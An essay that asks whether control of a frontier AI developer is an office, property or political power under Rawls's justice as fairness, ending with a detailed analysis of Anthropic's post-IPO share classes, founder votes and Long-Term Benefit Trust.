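# Is control of a frontier AI developer an office, a property right or political power?

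## Rawls's three sets of rules and why classification matters

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Directors, founders and large shareholders control such companies, and government officials oversee them. Whether it is just for these people to have that power depends partly on what kind of power it is. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) argued in his theory of justice as fairness that a society's main institutions should follow two principles that free and equal people would choose under fair conditions. The principles treat jobs, possessions and political power differently, so anyone who wants to apply them to the control of a company has to decide which of these that control is.

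A founder and a few colleagues might hold a special share that decides most shareholder votes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it carries 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote but no economic rights, and it is held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. A separate trust elects most of the directors. The arrangement is no longer just a proposal, since Anthropic completed its public offering in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

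One can describe the founder's position as a job, because it carries a defined power under the company's charter that somebody else could in principle exercise. The question is then how people come to hold the job, and whether an equally able person from a poorer family had the same chance of getting it.

But a share is also property. If we treat it that way, the questions are whether the law should let private persons own large productive assets, how widely it should spread their ownership, and whether the resulting inequality helps those who have least.

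One can also describe the position as rule over others, because the founder's votes may affect people who have no vote in the company and may give the founder unusual influence with governments. The question is then whether citizens of every class have a roughly equal chance at such power, which is much harder for a founder to answer comfortably.

### The two principles

Rawls wrote his principles for the "basic structure", meaning the main political, legal and economic institutions taken as one system. Philosophers dispute whether a single company belongs to it. He argued for the principles through a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives of the citizens must agree on principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides the class, race, sex, talents and convictions of the people they represent, so no representative can tilt the principles in their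 own side's favour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* reproduces the wording on which Rawls finally settled, in his book *Justice as Fairness* (2001). In plainer words:

1. Every person has the same claim, which nothing can cancel, to a fully adequate set of equal basic liberties. The set has to be one that everybody can enjoy at once.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to offices and positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. The latter condition is the difference principle.

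The basic liberties are a list, not liberty in general. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) names political liberty (the right to vote and to hold public office), freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of thought and conscience, protection from assault and psychological oppression, the right to own personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Under Rawls's rules, a government may limit one of these liberties only to protect another or to fit them all together, and the resulting system must be the same for everyone.

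Two citizens can hold the same right and get very different use out of it. In *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, the philosopher William Edmundson gives the example of free speech, which is worth more to a woman who owns a newspaper than to one without the leisure to read it. Rawls called this usefulness the worth of liberty. For most liberties, he accepted that their worth varies with wealth and authority, provided those inequalities satisfy the difference principle.

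For the political liberties, Rawls also required fair value. Citizens with similar gifts and motivation must have roughly equal chances to influence government policy and attain political authority, whatever their economic and social class. Edmundson points out that this concerns the chance to influence politics, not merely to take part. Nobody is obliged to enter politics, and a citizen who stays out still has fair value if she would have had about as much influence as others by entering. Rawls thought that fair value needs public funds for elections, limits on campaign contributions and substantially equal access to the media.

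Fair equality of opportunity governs access to offices and positions. An office is a role with defined powers and duties that exists apart from the person who fills it. Rawls's first, provisional statement of the principles in 1971 asked only for positions "open to all", a phrase he later in the same book said could be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, careers open to talents, anybody able and willing to strive for a position may compete for it. Rawls chose the stronger reading, which also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever class they were born into. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if talent and willingness are spread evenly across classes, about a quarter of the people in any type of occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families, and about a quarter from the richest.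 A ban on discrimination would not achieve that, so the state must also pay for good schooling for the less well-off. Rawls adds that the government should police the conduct of firms and private associations and prevent barriers to the more desirable positions.

The word "office" appears under both of Rawls's principles. The right to hold public office, meaning an office of the state whose powers come from law and affect citizens, is one of the basic liberties. Offices and positions in general fall under fair equality of opportunity. Showing that a role is an office therefore does not establish which standard it has to meet.

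The difference principle governs inequalities of income and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with four imaginary economies, comparing the average lifetime income of the poorest, middle and richest groups in each. In economy A, all three groups get 10,000. The poorest and richest groups get 12,000 and 80,000 in B, 30,000 and 150,000 in C, and 20,000 and 500,000 in D.

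The principle selects C, where the poorest group does best. D produces far more in total, and the middle group would slightly prefer it (100,000 against 90,000 in C), but the poorest get 20,000 instead of 30,000. A is strictly equal but leaves everyone worse off than they need to be.

Rawls discusses a case close to that of founders. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what could justify the better prospects of people who start out in the entrepreneurial class compared with those who start out as unskilled labourers. He answers that the gap is permissible only if narrowing it would make the labourers even worse off. That might be so if the prospect of wealth encourages innovation that eventually benefits them. Rawls declines to judge how far this is true, but he holds that anyone defending the inequality has to show something of the kind.

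The difference principle covers both money and the powers that go with positions of responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. An unequal share of authority therefore needs a defence even where no income comes with it.

Rawls's principles apply to positions and the rules that create them. He was explicit that they do not apply to the allotment of particular goods to people "identified by their proper names". Applying them to a founder's share means judging the rule that allows it to exist and the prospects of everyone who lives under that rule, not whether the founder deserves it.

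### Priority among the principles

Rawls put the principles in a fixed order, which he called serial or lexical. An earlier principle must be satisfied before a later one applies, much as a dictionary sorts words by first letter before second. Equal basic liberties, with the fair value of the political liberties, come first, followed by fair equality of opportunity and then the difference principle.

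Because of this order, Rawls holds that justice forbids people to give up certain political rights for a large economic gain, even willingly, except in extenuating circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a military draft that exempts college students because educated civilians raise economic output. A draft severely restricts a basic liberty, so it must fall equally on everyone able to serve, even if that slows economic growth.

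How we classify the founder's position therefore determines what a defence of founder control must show. Suppose a defender argues that founder control makes the company more productive and that the poorest citizens gain more from it than from any alternative. If the position is only a matter of economic advantage, this defence is sufficient, provided its factual claims are true. If the position is an office, the defender must first show that people had a fair chance to obtain it. If it is political power that upsets the fair value of citizens' political liberties, no economic benefit can justify it.

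### Property and two kinds of just economy

An owner cannot settle this by appealing to a basic right of property, because in Rawls's theory that right covers only personal property, the possessions that a person needs for independence and self-respect. Rawls states that the right to own "means of production", which are productive assets such as factories, land and large companies, is not basic and that the priority of liberty does not protect it. He took the term from Marx without defining it further, and Edmundson thinks he must have meant only the "commanding heights" of the economy and not small businesses.

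Rawls left two wider rights off the list. One is a private right to own and bequeath productive assets and natural resources. The other is an equal right of all citizens to take part in controlling such assets under social ownership. Edmundson reports two reasons for this. The first is that neither right is essential to the capacities that citizens need as free and equal persons, or to their self-respect. The second is that a sensible choice between the two rights depends on a country's history and institutions, which the parties in the original position do not know. The law may therefore allow private ownership of large companies or not, depending on which arrangement best meets the two principles.

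Rawls thought two kinds of economy could meet them. One, a property-owning democracy, is a market society that spreads ownership of productive assets and skills widely from the start, so that no small class controls the economy or politics. A welfare state, by contrast, leaves large fortunes in place and then transfers income to those who fall behind. In *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, O'Neill lists the typical policies of a property-owning democracy as a wide dispersal of capital, heavy taxes on inheritance and large gifts, and safeguards against the influence of wealth on politics.

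Liberal socialism is a democratic market society in which the public owns the means of production. Citizens keep their basic liberties and free choice of occupation. Firms still respond to market prices, and workers' councils or publicly appointed managers may run them. Rawls held that the choice between the two systems depends on each country's traditions and circumstances.

### The four stages

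Principles this general do not settle what a company's charter may contain. Rawls therefore described a sequence of four points of view, each bound by the decisions made at the earlier ones, with the veil of ignorance lifting a little further at each. He meant the sequence as a device for reasoning, not as an account of how real conventions and parliaments behave.

- In the original position, the parties choose the principles of justice. They know general truths about human society and nothing particular about their own.
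- At the constitutional stage, delegates learn their society's resources, level of economic development and political culture, though still not their own place in it. They design the powers of government and the basic rights of citizens, and equal basic liberty is their main standard.
- At the legislative stage, lawmakers have the full range of economic and social facts, and still no knowledge of their personal interests. They pass economic and social laws under fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, within the limits of the constitution.
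- In the last stage, judges and administrators apply the rules to particular cases and citizens follow them. Everyone now knows everything relevant.

The stage a question belongs to affects how firmly anyone can answer it. Rawls thought violations of the equal liberties are often plain to see, while reasonable people will disagree about economic policy. Often the most one can say of an economic law is that it is not clearly unjust. If the principles allow several laws, whichever one a just legislature enacts is just. The stage also affects who may enforce the answer. Rawls kept the difference principle out of the constitution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that judges could not use it to overrule a legislature.

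Much about the control of companies therefore depends on which set of rules covers ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places decisions about the organisation of the economy and the institution of property at the legislative stage. On that view, one just society might permit founder shares and another might forbid them. Edmundson argues instead that no society can guarantee the fair value of political liberty while private persons own the means of production, and that prudent framers would therefore settle the question of ownership in the constitution. If he is right, and if a frontier developer is among the commanding heights of the economy, no ordinary statute could make private ownership of one just, however well it served the poor.

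### The order of the questions

The first step in classifying a position of control is to ask whether Rawls's principles apply inside a company at all, because the rest of the analysis changes if they do not. The second is to break the position into its separate rights and powers. Control rights are powers to vote, appoint, remove, direct or veto within a company; economic rights are claims to its dividends, sale value and remaining assets. One person may hold either without the other, and a single title may cover several distinct powers. Each power then needs to be tested separately as an office, as property and as political power. Some powers will pass more than one test, and only those require a decision about which rule prevails, with the priority of the principles as a guide.

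Four positions need to be classified this way. A board seat gives a director a vote on the company's major decisions and on who runs it. Founder control is the founders' power to decide shareholder votes, usually through shares that carry more votes than their economic value would give them. A major equity stake may bring great wealth, and it may carry many votes, few or none. A government post that oversees frontier AI gives an official legal powers over the developers but no ownership stake in them.

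## Do principles of justice apply inside a company?

If Rawls's principles don't apply inside a company, a board seat and a founder's share would both be private arrangements outside his theory. It would then make no difference whether the seat counts as an office or the share as property, and only the government posts would need classifying.

### Society and the associations within it

Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure of society and left people fairly free within it. He thought this structure needed regulating because honest dealing does not keep a society fair by itself. Even if everybody keeps every contract and nobody cheats, wealth can gather in a few families over several generations, until the people who bargain with them have little choice but to accept what they offer. The invisible hand, Rawls wrote, then "guides things in the wrong direction". No single buyer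 or employer can prevent this, so he gave the task to institutions that set the terms for everyone, such as the tax system and the law of property.

Rawls went no further because he valued freedom of association. People form churches, universities, clubs and firms for their own purposes, and rules that suit a whole society may not suit these groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to Rawls's general view that the correct principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing. Norman (2015), in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, recalls Rawls's analogy with American professional sport. Before each season the weakest teams get first pick of the new players, and after that every team plays to win.

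Associations still have to respect limits that the principles of justice set from outside. In Rawls's example, churches can excommunicate heretics but cannot burn them. The limits can also go beyond a ban on violence. As Gabriel (2022) points out in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he still required society to organise them in a way that protects the fair value of the political liberties.

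Companies are hard to place in this scheme. Rawls usually described firms as private associations, like universities, but he also counted the legally recognised forms of property and the organisation of the economy as parts of the basic structure, and a corporation is a form of property. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state*, point to a late passage in which he suggested that workplace democracy might affect citizens' political liberties but left the question to others.

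### Singer's argument

The political theorist Abraham Singer concluded in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance* (2015) that Rawls's theory of justice cannot apply to companies at all. Singer took up the main disputes about how corporations should work, which Welch and Ly list in a 2017 reply: what corporate governance is for, who should take part in it, who should own corporations, what powers firms have over their employees, and whether firms should aim at anything besides profit. He thought the answers matter a great deal for the justice of a society, but that Rawls's theory supplies none of them.

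1. Rawls's principles apply only to the basic structure, and voluntary associations and individual transactions fall outside it.
2. The basic structure consists of the institutions that coerce people through law.
3. Corporate governance does not coerce people in this way, because employees who dislike how a company is run can leave it.
4. Corporate governance therefore falls outside the basic structure, and the principles do not govern it.

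Singer supports the conclusion with another contrast he finds in Rawls. A society has no final aims of its own, but people form associations for particular purposes, and a corporation plainly has aims.

Singer still thinks the state should regulate businesses from outside, and he considers it a weakness of the theory that it doesn't cover how they are governed internally, whatever one's view of corporations. Someone who finds founder control unjust could accept his whole argument and look for a different theory.

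The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. Berkey (2020), in *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics*, rejects the first. Berkey argues that we should worry about corporations because of their effect on people's economic and social conditions, whether or not corporations belong to the basic structure. On this view, corporations have reasons of justice to promote the aims of the principles of justice directly. This is a strained reading of Rawls, who built his theory around the special role of the basic structure, but it might still be the right view about justice.

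Rawls's own account gives reason to doubt the second premise. He sometimes described the basic structure as a legal framework, but he also said it matters because of its profound and pervasive effects on people's lives. And he counted the family as part of it, though families cannot pass or enforce laws.

### Whether people can leave

Most of the dispute has been about the third premise. In *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016), Sandrine Blanc replies to Singer that the possibility of exit does not settle the status of corporate governance, and that corporate law is itself coercive. The second point matters because employees can change employers but cannot choose the rules under which all employers operate. An employee who resigns escapes one company's managers, but the next company will operate under the same corporate law, and courts will enforce its charter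 too.

Mukherjee (2026), in *A Rawlsian Approach to Business Ethics*, argues that a formal right to resign is not enough for freedom of association at work, because economic conditions can coerce people even when nobody intends it. He holds that employment is legitimate only if workers have a meaningful chance to leave, and he expects public institutions to secure that chance because managers' good character cannot.

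Blanc and Al-Amoudi had already worked out a version of this idea in detail. They start from Rawls's primary goods, the things people need whatever their plans in life: basic rights, free movement and choice of occupation, powers and positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. They propose that an institution belongs to the basic structure if and only if it has a systemic influence on how these goods are distributed. It has such an influence when it changes what people can expect in a social position they did not choose and cannot escape. An effect on any such position is enough for rights and freedom of occupation, but for authority, income and self-respect, only effects on the worst-off position count.

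Under this test, most business decisions stay private, such as what to make and where to build a factory, because customers and staff can usually go elsewhere. The procedure for dismissing a chief executive also stays private, but the one for dismissing low-paid workers may not, particularly where unemployment benefits are limited.

The test also means that the same company, with the same charter, could fall outside the basic structure in one decade and inside it in another. Blanc and Al-Amoudi argue that Rawls could ignore how companies are run internally because he assumed a strong welfare state. If people can live decently without a particular job, then somebody who accepts a strict hierarchy at work has really chosen it, as people choose to join an army or a religious order. Western welfare states have weakened since the mid-1970s, and many workers now take jobs they would otherwise refuse.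 Blanc and Al-Amoudi conclude that the law should require more democratic decision-making in firms while welfare states remain weak. They would accept authoritarian companies again if governments restored the welfare state, provided the companies did not systematically affect the distribution of primary goods.

Much then depends on whether rules inside companies affect distribution at all, and economists disagree. Maitland, whose work Blanc and Al-Amoudi discuss, argues that a rule giving workers job security leaves them no better off in the long run, because stockholders recover the cost by lowering wages or moving their money. Witztum replies that a rule covering several industries does transfer resources from stockholders to workers, although total output may fall. Blanc and Al-Amoudi side with Witztum, but his argument is about rules that apply widely, so it supports applying the principles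 to general laws more than to a single firm's bylaws.

Frontier AI developers fit this debate badly. Their researchers are well paid and can usually find work with a competitor, so these companies would easily pass a test based only on employees. But most people with a stake in how the companies are run have never worked for them, and they cannot resign from a labour market that AI has changed. The systemic test covers these people because it is based on everyone's expectations, but it requires evidence that a company's control arrangements affect those expectations. Evidence that AI affects the worst-off does not show that they would do better if founders had fewer votes.

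### Why the inside of the firm matters

Rawls had an economic reason for paying little attention to such arrangements. In *A Theory of Justice* he said that firms take the prices of what they buy and sell as given and plan accordingly, "whatever the internal nature of firms". It would then hardly matter to how markets work whether entrepreneurs, the state or the workers were in charge. Norman objects that this is true only by definition, within a model of perfect competition. Real firms make much of their profit from market failures. They push costs on to other people, exploit what customers and regulators do not know, or build up market power, and how hard they try to do these things depends on who controls them.

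Norman gives the example of a corporation that may legally pollute the local water. Cleaning up would cost money without improving its reputation. Even a chief executive who wants to clean up is under pressure not to, because the share price would fall and the board might blame her. If it did not, investors could buy the company and replace her. If the firm were instead a cooperative owned by its suppliers, who live near the plant, its board might well accept lower profits for cleaner water, and no outside investor could take the firm over to reverse the decision.

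Like the cooperative's owners, founders with a majority of the votes can refuse a takeover, so they can spend money on safety that ordinary shareholders would rather keep. They can also ignore shareholders who want to spend more on it. The cooperative's owners have a reason to care about the water because they live beside it, but a founder's special shares don't guarantee a similar connection to the people AI may harm.

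Norman therefore asks egalitarians to look inside the firm, which economists call a "black box", though he expects them to find this uncomfortable. They want a just society to benefit from efficient markets, and the economy grew extraordinarily fast in the decades when large public corporations dominated it. A Rawlsian who restricts the corporate form may lose some of the wealth that would have helped the poorest, but if she leaves it alone, she has to accept firms that look for profitable ways to harm people and lobby against the rules meant to stop them. Norman discusses a compromise by the philosopher Joseph Heath, which he calls a bitter pill for egalitarians. They would stop applying their norms of equality to ordinary market dealings, accept efficiency as the standard there, and protect people with limits imposed from outside the market, such as a minimum wage.

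In *A Rawlsian Rule for Corporate Governance*, Rönnegard and Smith (2023) accept that actual companies are associations, but argue that principles of justice apply to the corporate legal form, the type of organisation that the law allows people to set up. The legal form is a kind of property, so it belongs to the basic structure, and legislators must design it to satisfy the principles. A company created with it need not satisfy them internally, for instance by giving its members equal liberties, although it must obey laws that secure fair equality of opportunity for its positions. Rönnegard and Smith note that Singer himself later distinguished corporate law, which the state imposes, from the governance arrangements that companies make for themselves.

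Rönnegard and Smith's rule for legislators has two steps. Legislators first decide whether outside laws or control rights within the company would better protect citizens' basic liberties. They then choose between control by shareholders and control by a wider group, according to which is more economically efficient. Rönnegard and Smith expect outside laws to protect liberties better in most cases, but that is less certain for frontier AI. If regulators cannot understand or keep up with what a developer is doing, the rule might favour giving somebody a protective vote inside the company on grounds of liberty, which comes before efficiency.

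### Whether frontier AI changes the answer

Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that the basic structure is best understood as a composite of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable ways of doing things. Examples include courts that use software to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, and welfare offices and lenders that rely on algorithms. On this view the technology is part of how the institution works, so principles of justice apply to it too.

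Gabriel gives two grounds. The first is that AI now affects what Rawls called background justice, the fair conditions that honest transactions can erode over time. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in which a credit-scoring system labels a borrower a risk, the lender charges her more, and the higher price makes her more likely to default. The second is that such systems have a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances.

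Gabriel's argument is persuasive for AI in courts, welfare offices and banks, but it shows much less about who should control an AI developer. A court must be able to justify its use of a model to the people it judges, and Gabriel infers that developers have a duty to test such systems and explain their performance in terms the public can discuss. These duties concern how a company behaves, and a company could fulfil them under almost any distribution of votes. Gabriel is also cautious about AI outside major institutions, such as search and recommendation systems. He thinks these systems probably have profound effects, but that it is unclear whether background justice depends on them, and he calls the attempt to extend the principles to them somewhat inconclusive. Much everyday use of general-purpose chatbots seems closer to these cases than to the use of AI in parole decisions.

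Westerstrand (2025) argues in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* that companies that provide such systems belong to the basic structure and share responsibility for social justice. One of her cases is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. When ProPublica journalists found that it overestimated the risk from black defendants more often than from white ones, its maker replied that the program was fair by a different measure. A private company had in effect chosen what fairness meant in court, and judges and defendants could not see how the program reached its results.

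Westerstrand also disputes Singer's view that outside regulation is enough. She argues that regulators struggle with systems whose effects become clear only after release, and that large technology companies lobby heavily over the rules, as they did during the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. She is unimpressed when companies such as Anthropic consult citizens about their AI, because the companies still decide whom to ask and whether to ask again.

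The difficulties she describes are real, but they do not clearly support her remedy. If companies use their influence to weaken laws, relying on their sense of justice is risky. She replies that ethical conduct is good for business, citing among other things a Deloitte survey in which 89 percent of senior executives agreed that their company's ethical and governance structures encourage innovation, but the survey records only executives' opinions of their own companies. She also concedes that nobody has a measure of how profound an effect must be before a provider joins the basic structure. And a frontier developer is often a step further from the decision than the maker of COMPAS was, because it sells a general model that other organisations adapt.

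A company would not have to run itself by Rawls's two principles even if it belonged to the basic structure. Rawls placed the family in the basic structure but held that the principles do not apply directly to its internal life. They protect its members as citizens, but parents need not treat their children according to the difference principle. Both sides of the dispute therefore tend to overestimate how much depends on whether a company belongs to the basic structure. Frontier AI gives society stronger reasons to regulate developers, including how they are controlled, but those reasons do not by themselves show that a developer must meet the same standards of justice internally as a society.

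### What each answer leaves to classify

If the principles do apply inside the firm, as Berkey's view might suggest, the company itself would have to give equally able and motivated people the same chance of a board seat. Founders would have to show that their additional authority works to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, even where the law did not require this. Every later test would apply to each company directly. This would limit freedom of association, since people could no longer set up a company on whatever terms suit its purpose, even if that purpose were safety.

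If the principles do not apply to companies at all, classifying a board seat or a founder's votes has no consequences within Rawls's theory. Government posts that oversee AI would still be public offices, taxes on the wealth from an equity stake would belong to the economic system, and the fair value of the political liberties would limit what founders may spend on elections. But the claim that the classification has no consequences is hard to defend, because it requires corporate law to fall outside the basic structure along with companies. Rawls himself includes the legal forms of property in the basic structure. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, also holds in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin A Kordana* (2024) that the difference principle applies to much of the law of property and contract, on which company charters depend.

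The best-supported answer is that principles of justice apply to the law that shapes companies. This fits what Rawls wrote about associations and property, and it is consistent with Singer's argument, because he accepts that the state may regulate companies from outside. In the later tests, the question about founder control is therefore whether a just legislature would allow shares with extra votes in a frontier AI developer, and on what conditions.

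## Listing the separate powers that make up control

A legislature needs to know what founder shares let their holders do before it can decide whether to allow them. The word "control" is too broad to be useful here. It covers control rights, which at an AI company may include a veto over the release of a model, but people also use it loosely for receiving profits, selling the stake and leaving it to heirs. The owner of a small shop has all the powers on this list that apply to a shop. In a frontier AI developer, different people usually hold them, so a judgement about one power may not fit the others.

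In the twentieth century, A. M. Honoré listed the rights that make up ownership, and Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied how those rights were divided among different people in large American companies.

### What an owner has

In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the legal philosopher Honoré listed eleven "incidents" of ownership, mostly rights and a few burdens, that the law gives a person who fully owns a thing, such as a house. He thought these were much the same across mature legal systems.

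- **Possession:** the owner has exclusive physical control of the thing.
- **Use:** she may enjoy it herself.
- **Management:** she decides how the thing is to be used and by whom.
- **Income:** she keeps what it earns, such as rent.
- **Capital:** she may sell it, give it away, use it up or destroy it.
- **Security:** nobody may normally take it from her while she remains solvent.
- **Transmissibility:** she can pass it on to her heirs.
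- **Absence of term:** her ownership has no expiry date.
- **Duty to prevent harm:** she may not use it, or let others use it, in ways that harm people.
- **Liability to execution:** her creditors can take it if she does not pay her debts.
- **Residuary character:** when somebody else's lesser right in the thing ends, such as a lease, that right returns to her.

Honoré held that the incidents of ownership are together enough to make someone an owner, but that no single one is necessary. A landlady who has let her house for ten years still owns it, even though she can't live in it or walk in when she likes.

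Rawls's basic right to property does not cover large productive assets, so a legislature that follows him can decide on each incident of company ownership separately instead of accepting or rejecting private ownership as a whole. It might let private persons take the income from a company while limiting their say in how to run it.

Honoré's list needs an adjustment for companies, because the company owns its data centres and the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), while a shareholder owns only a share, which is a set of claims on the company. She has nearly every incident of ownership over the share, since she can keep it, sell it, bequeath it or lose it to creditors, but almost none over the company's assets. For frontier AI, the most important incident is the right to manage those assets, which includes deciding whether to train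 or release a model. Company law divides that right further among shareholders, directors and executives.

### How control came apart from ownership

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Berle and Means distinguished three functions: having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and acting with respect to it. A craftsman with his own workshop performed all three. The typical factory owner of the nineteenth century hired managers to act for him but kept the interest and the power. By the 1920s, the stockholders of the largest corporations had little left except the interest.

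The telephone company AT&T had more than half a million stockholders, and the largest owned less than one percent of the stock, too little to choose the board. In practice the executives chose the board, because they sent out the forms on which absent stockholders signed away their votes.

Berle and Means defined control as the actual power to select the board of directors, or a majority of it. By that measure, they judged that management controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and majority owners only 5 percent. In another 21 percent, control rested on what they called a legal device, such as issuing nonvoting stock to the public. One of their examples was the car maker Dodge Brothers, a company worth about 130 million dollars that a bank controlled by investing a little over two million.

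Such devices have become common again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

Berle and Means thought that separating ownership from control weakened the usual defence of private property. People who manage their own assets bear the results, which gives them a reason to manage well. Neither stockholders without power nor controllers without a stake can use that argument. Berle and Means concluded that passive stockholders had given up their claim to have the company run for them alone, but that the people in control had not earned a right to run it for themselves. The community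 could therefore demand that large companies serve society as a whole. They had no principle for deciding how much the community may demand, but a theory like Rawls's could provide one.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. It has five classes of common stock. The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, with Lichtenberg's account of the October version.

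| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder | How the right ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, the co-founders and others | No end date; the holder can sell |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders | No end date on the prospectus cover |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors | None | A limited liability company (LLC) of the seven co-founders | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
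| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Turns into Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No end date |

At Anthropic, voting power is separate from the power to appoint directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) draws on the final prospectus, which kept the 50.1 and 49.9 percent figures. The founders can outvote every other stockholder on general matters, but they elect only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, although one of those seats needs a further approval. By Berle and Means's definition, the trust therefore controls Anthropic, even though the founders hold most of the votes.

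Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' narrow voting right could therefore matter a good deal, although it brings them no money. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The founders' extra voting power would then pass to the holders of Class A shares, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

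Until the listing, the common stockholders elected two directors and investors with preferred stock elected a third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The founders' share now decides all three seats. Outside investors put in far more money but lost the only seat they had been able to fill by themselves.

The Class F share has few of Honoré's incidents. It gives the founders part of the right to manage, but no right to income or capital. It also has a term, since it lapses when too few founders remain, even if they want to keep it. A founder's children can inherit her Class A shares, but that would not stop the Class F share from lapsing. When it lapses, its votes go to the Class A holders, much as a house returns to its owner when a lease ends.

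If Amazon sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share becomes Class A and acquires a vote. Amazon can therefore sell a voting share that it could never have voted itself. The new vote dilutes the other Class A holders but does not weaken the founders, because all Class A shares together never exceed 49.9 percent of the vote.

Anthropic expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*), so for now the economic rights of Classes A and N consist mostly of the chance to sell shares at a higher price.

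### The founders' equity and the founders' votes

Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together hold about 1.68 billion. Their percentage of the company depends on the total share count, which can be estimated in three ways.

1. The October filing gave the Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg describes as about 5 percent of the company. This implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares and a founders' stake of 9.9 percent.
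2. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Dividing this by the price gives about 18.1 billion shares, of which the founders have 9.3 percent.
3. After the offering, Vonk puts the same fund at 6.5 percent of all stock. If the fund still had 846.8 million shares, the total was about 13 billion and the founders' stake was 12.9 percent.

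The higher totals probably include shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later, while the third counts only existing shares. A tenth is therefore a fair figure for the founders' eventual claim on the company's value, but 13 percent is better for comparison with their votes, since people cannot vote shares they have not yet received.

The founders have more than the 50.1 percent of the general vote that comes from Class F, because they can also vote their Class A shares. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that Amazon had 14.6 percent of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4 percent. If all of that is Class N, then together with the fund's 6.5 percent, at least 34.5 percent of the stock has no general vote. Class A is then at most 65.5 percent of the stock, or about 8.5 billion shares. The founders own roughly a fifth of those, which gives them another 9.8 percent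 of the general vote. The seven founders therefore have about 13 percent of the equity and about 60 percent of the general vote, a gap of about 47 percentage points.

Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which would widen the gap. By the same arithmetic, the seven would keep about 2.6 percent of the stock but still hold the Class F share and its 50.1 percent. Issuing new stock cannot dilute that share either. In the more familiar kind of founder control, each founder share carries perhaps ten votes, so a founder who sells or donates enough shares eventually loses the majority.

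No single founder has this power, however. Each owns under 2 percent of the stock, and a majority of the seven must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Four founders who agree, with about 7 percent of the stock between them, can decide the general vote. A founder who disagrees with the other six has only the votes on her own Class A shares. Testing "the founder's control" of Anthropic as if one person held it would therefore be a mistake.

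Buyers in the public offering are in the opposite position. They paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including a small part sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). The October filing warned that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote.

### Directing managers and stopping a model

Electing directors is a different power from telling managers what to do. Anthropic's trustees choose four directors, but the board oversees the executives, and each director has to use her own judgement about what is best for the company. A trustee who wants Anthropic to delay a model cannot order the delay directly. She can try to persuade directors, or persuade enough of her fellow trustees to replace them.

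The power to stop a model release is the hardest to locate. No class of Anthropic's stock carries it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes that the prospectus does not make it immediately clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. The charter in force before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The pseudonymous post on LessWrong presumes that this notice lets the trust act through its directors. The notice is useful but falls well short of a veto, since the directors would still have to be willing to intervene and do so in time.

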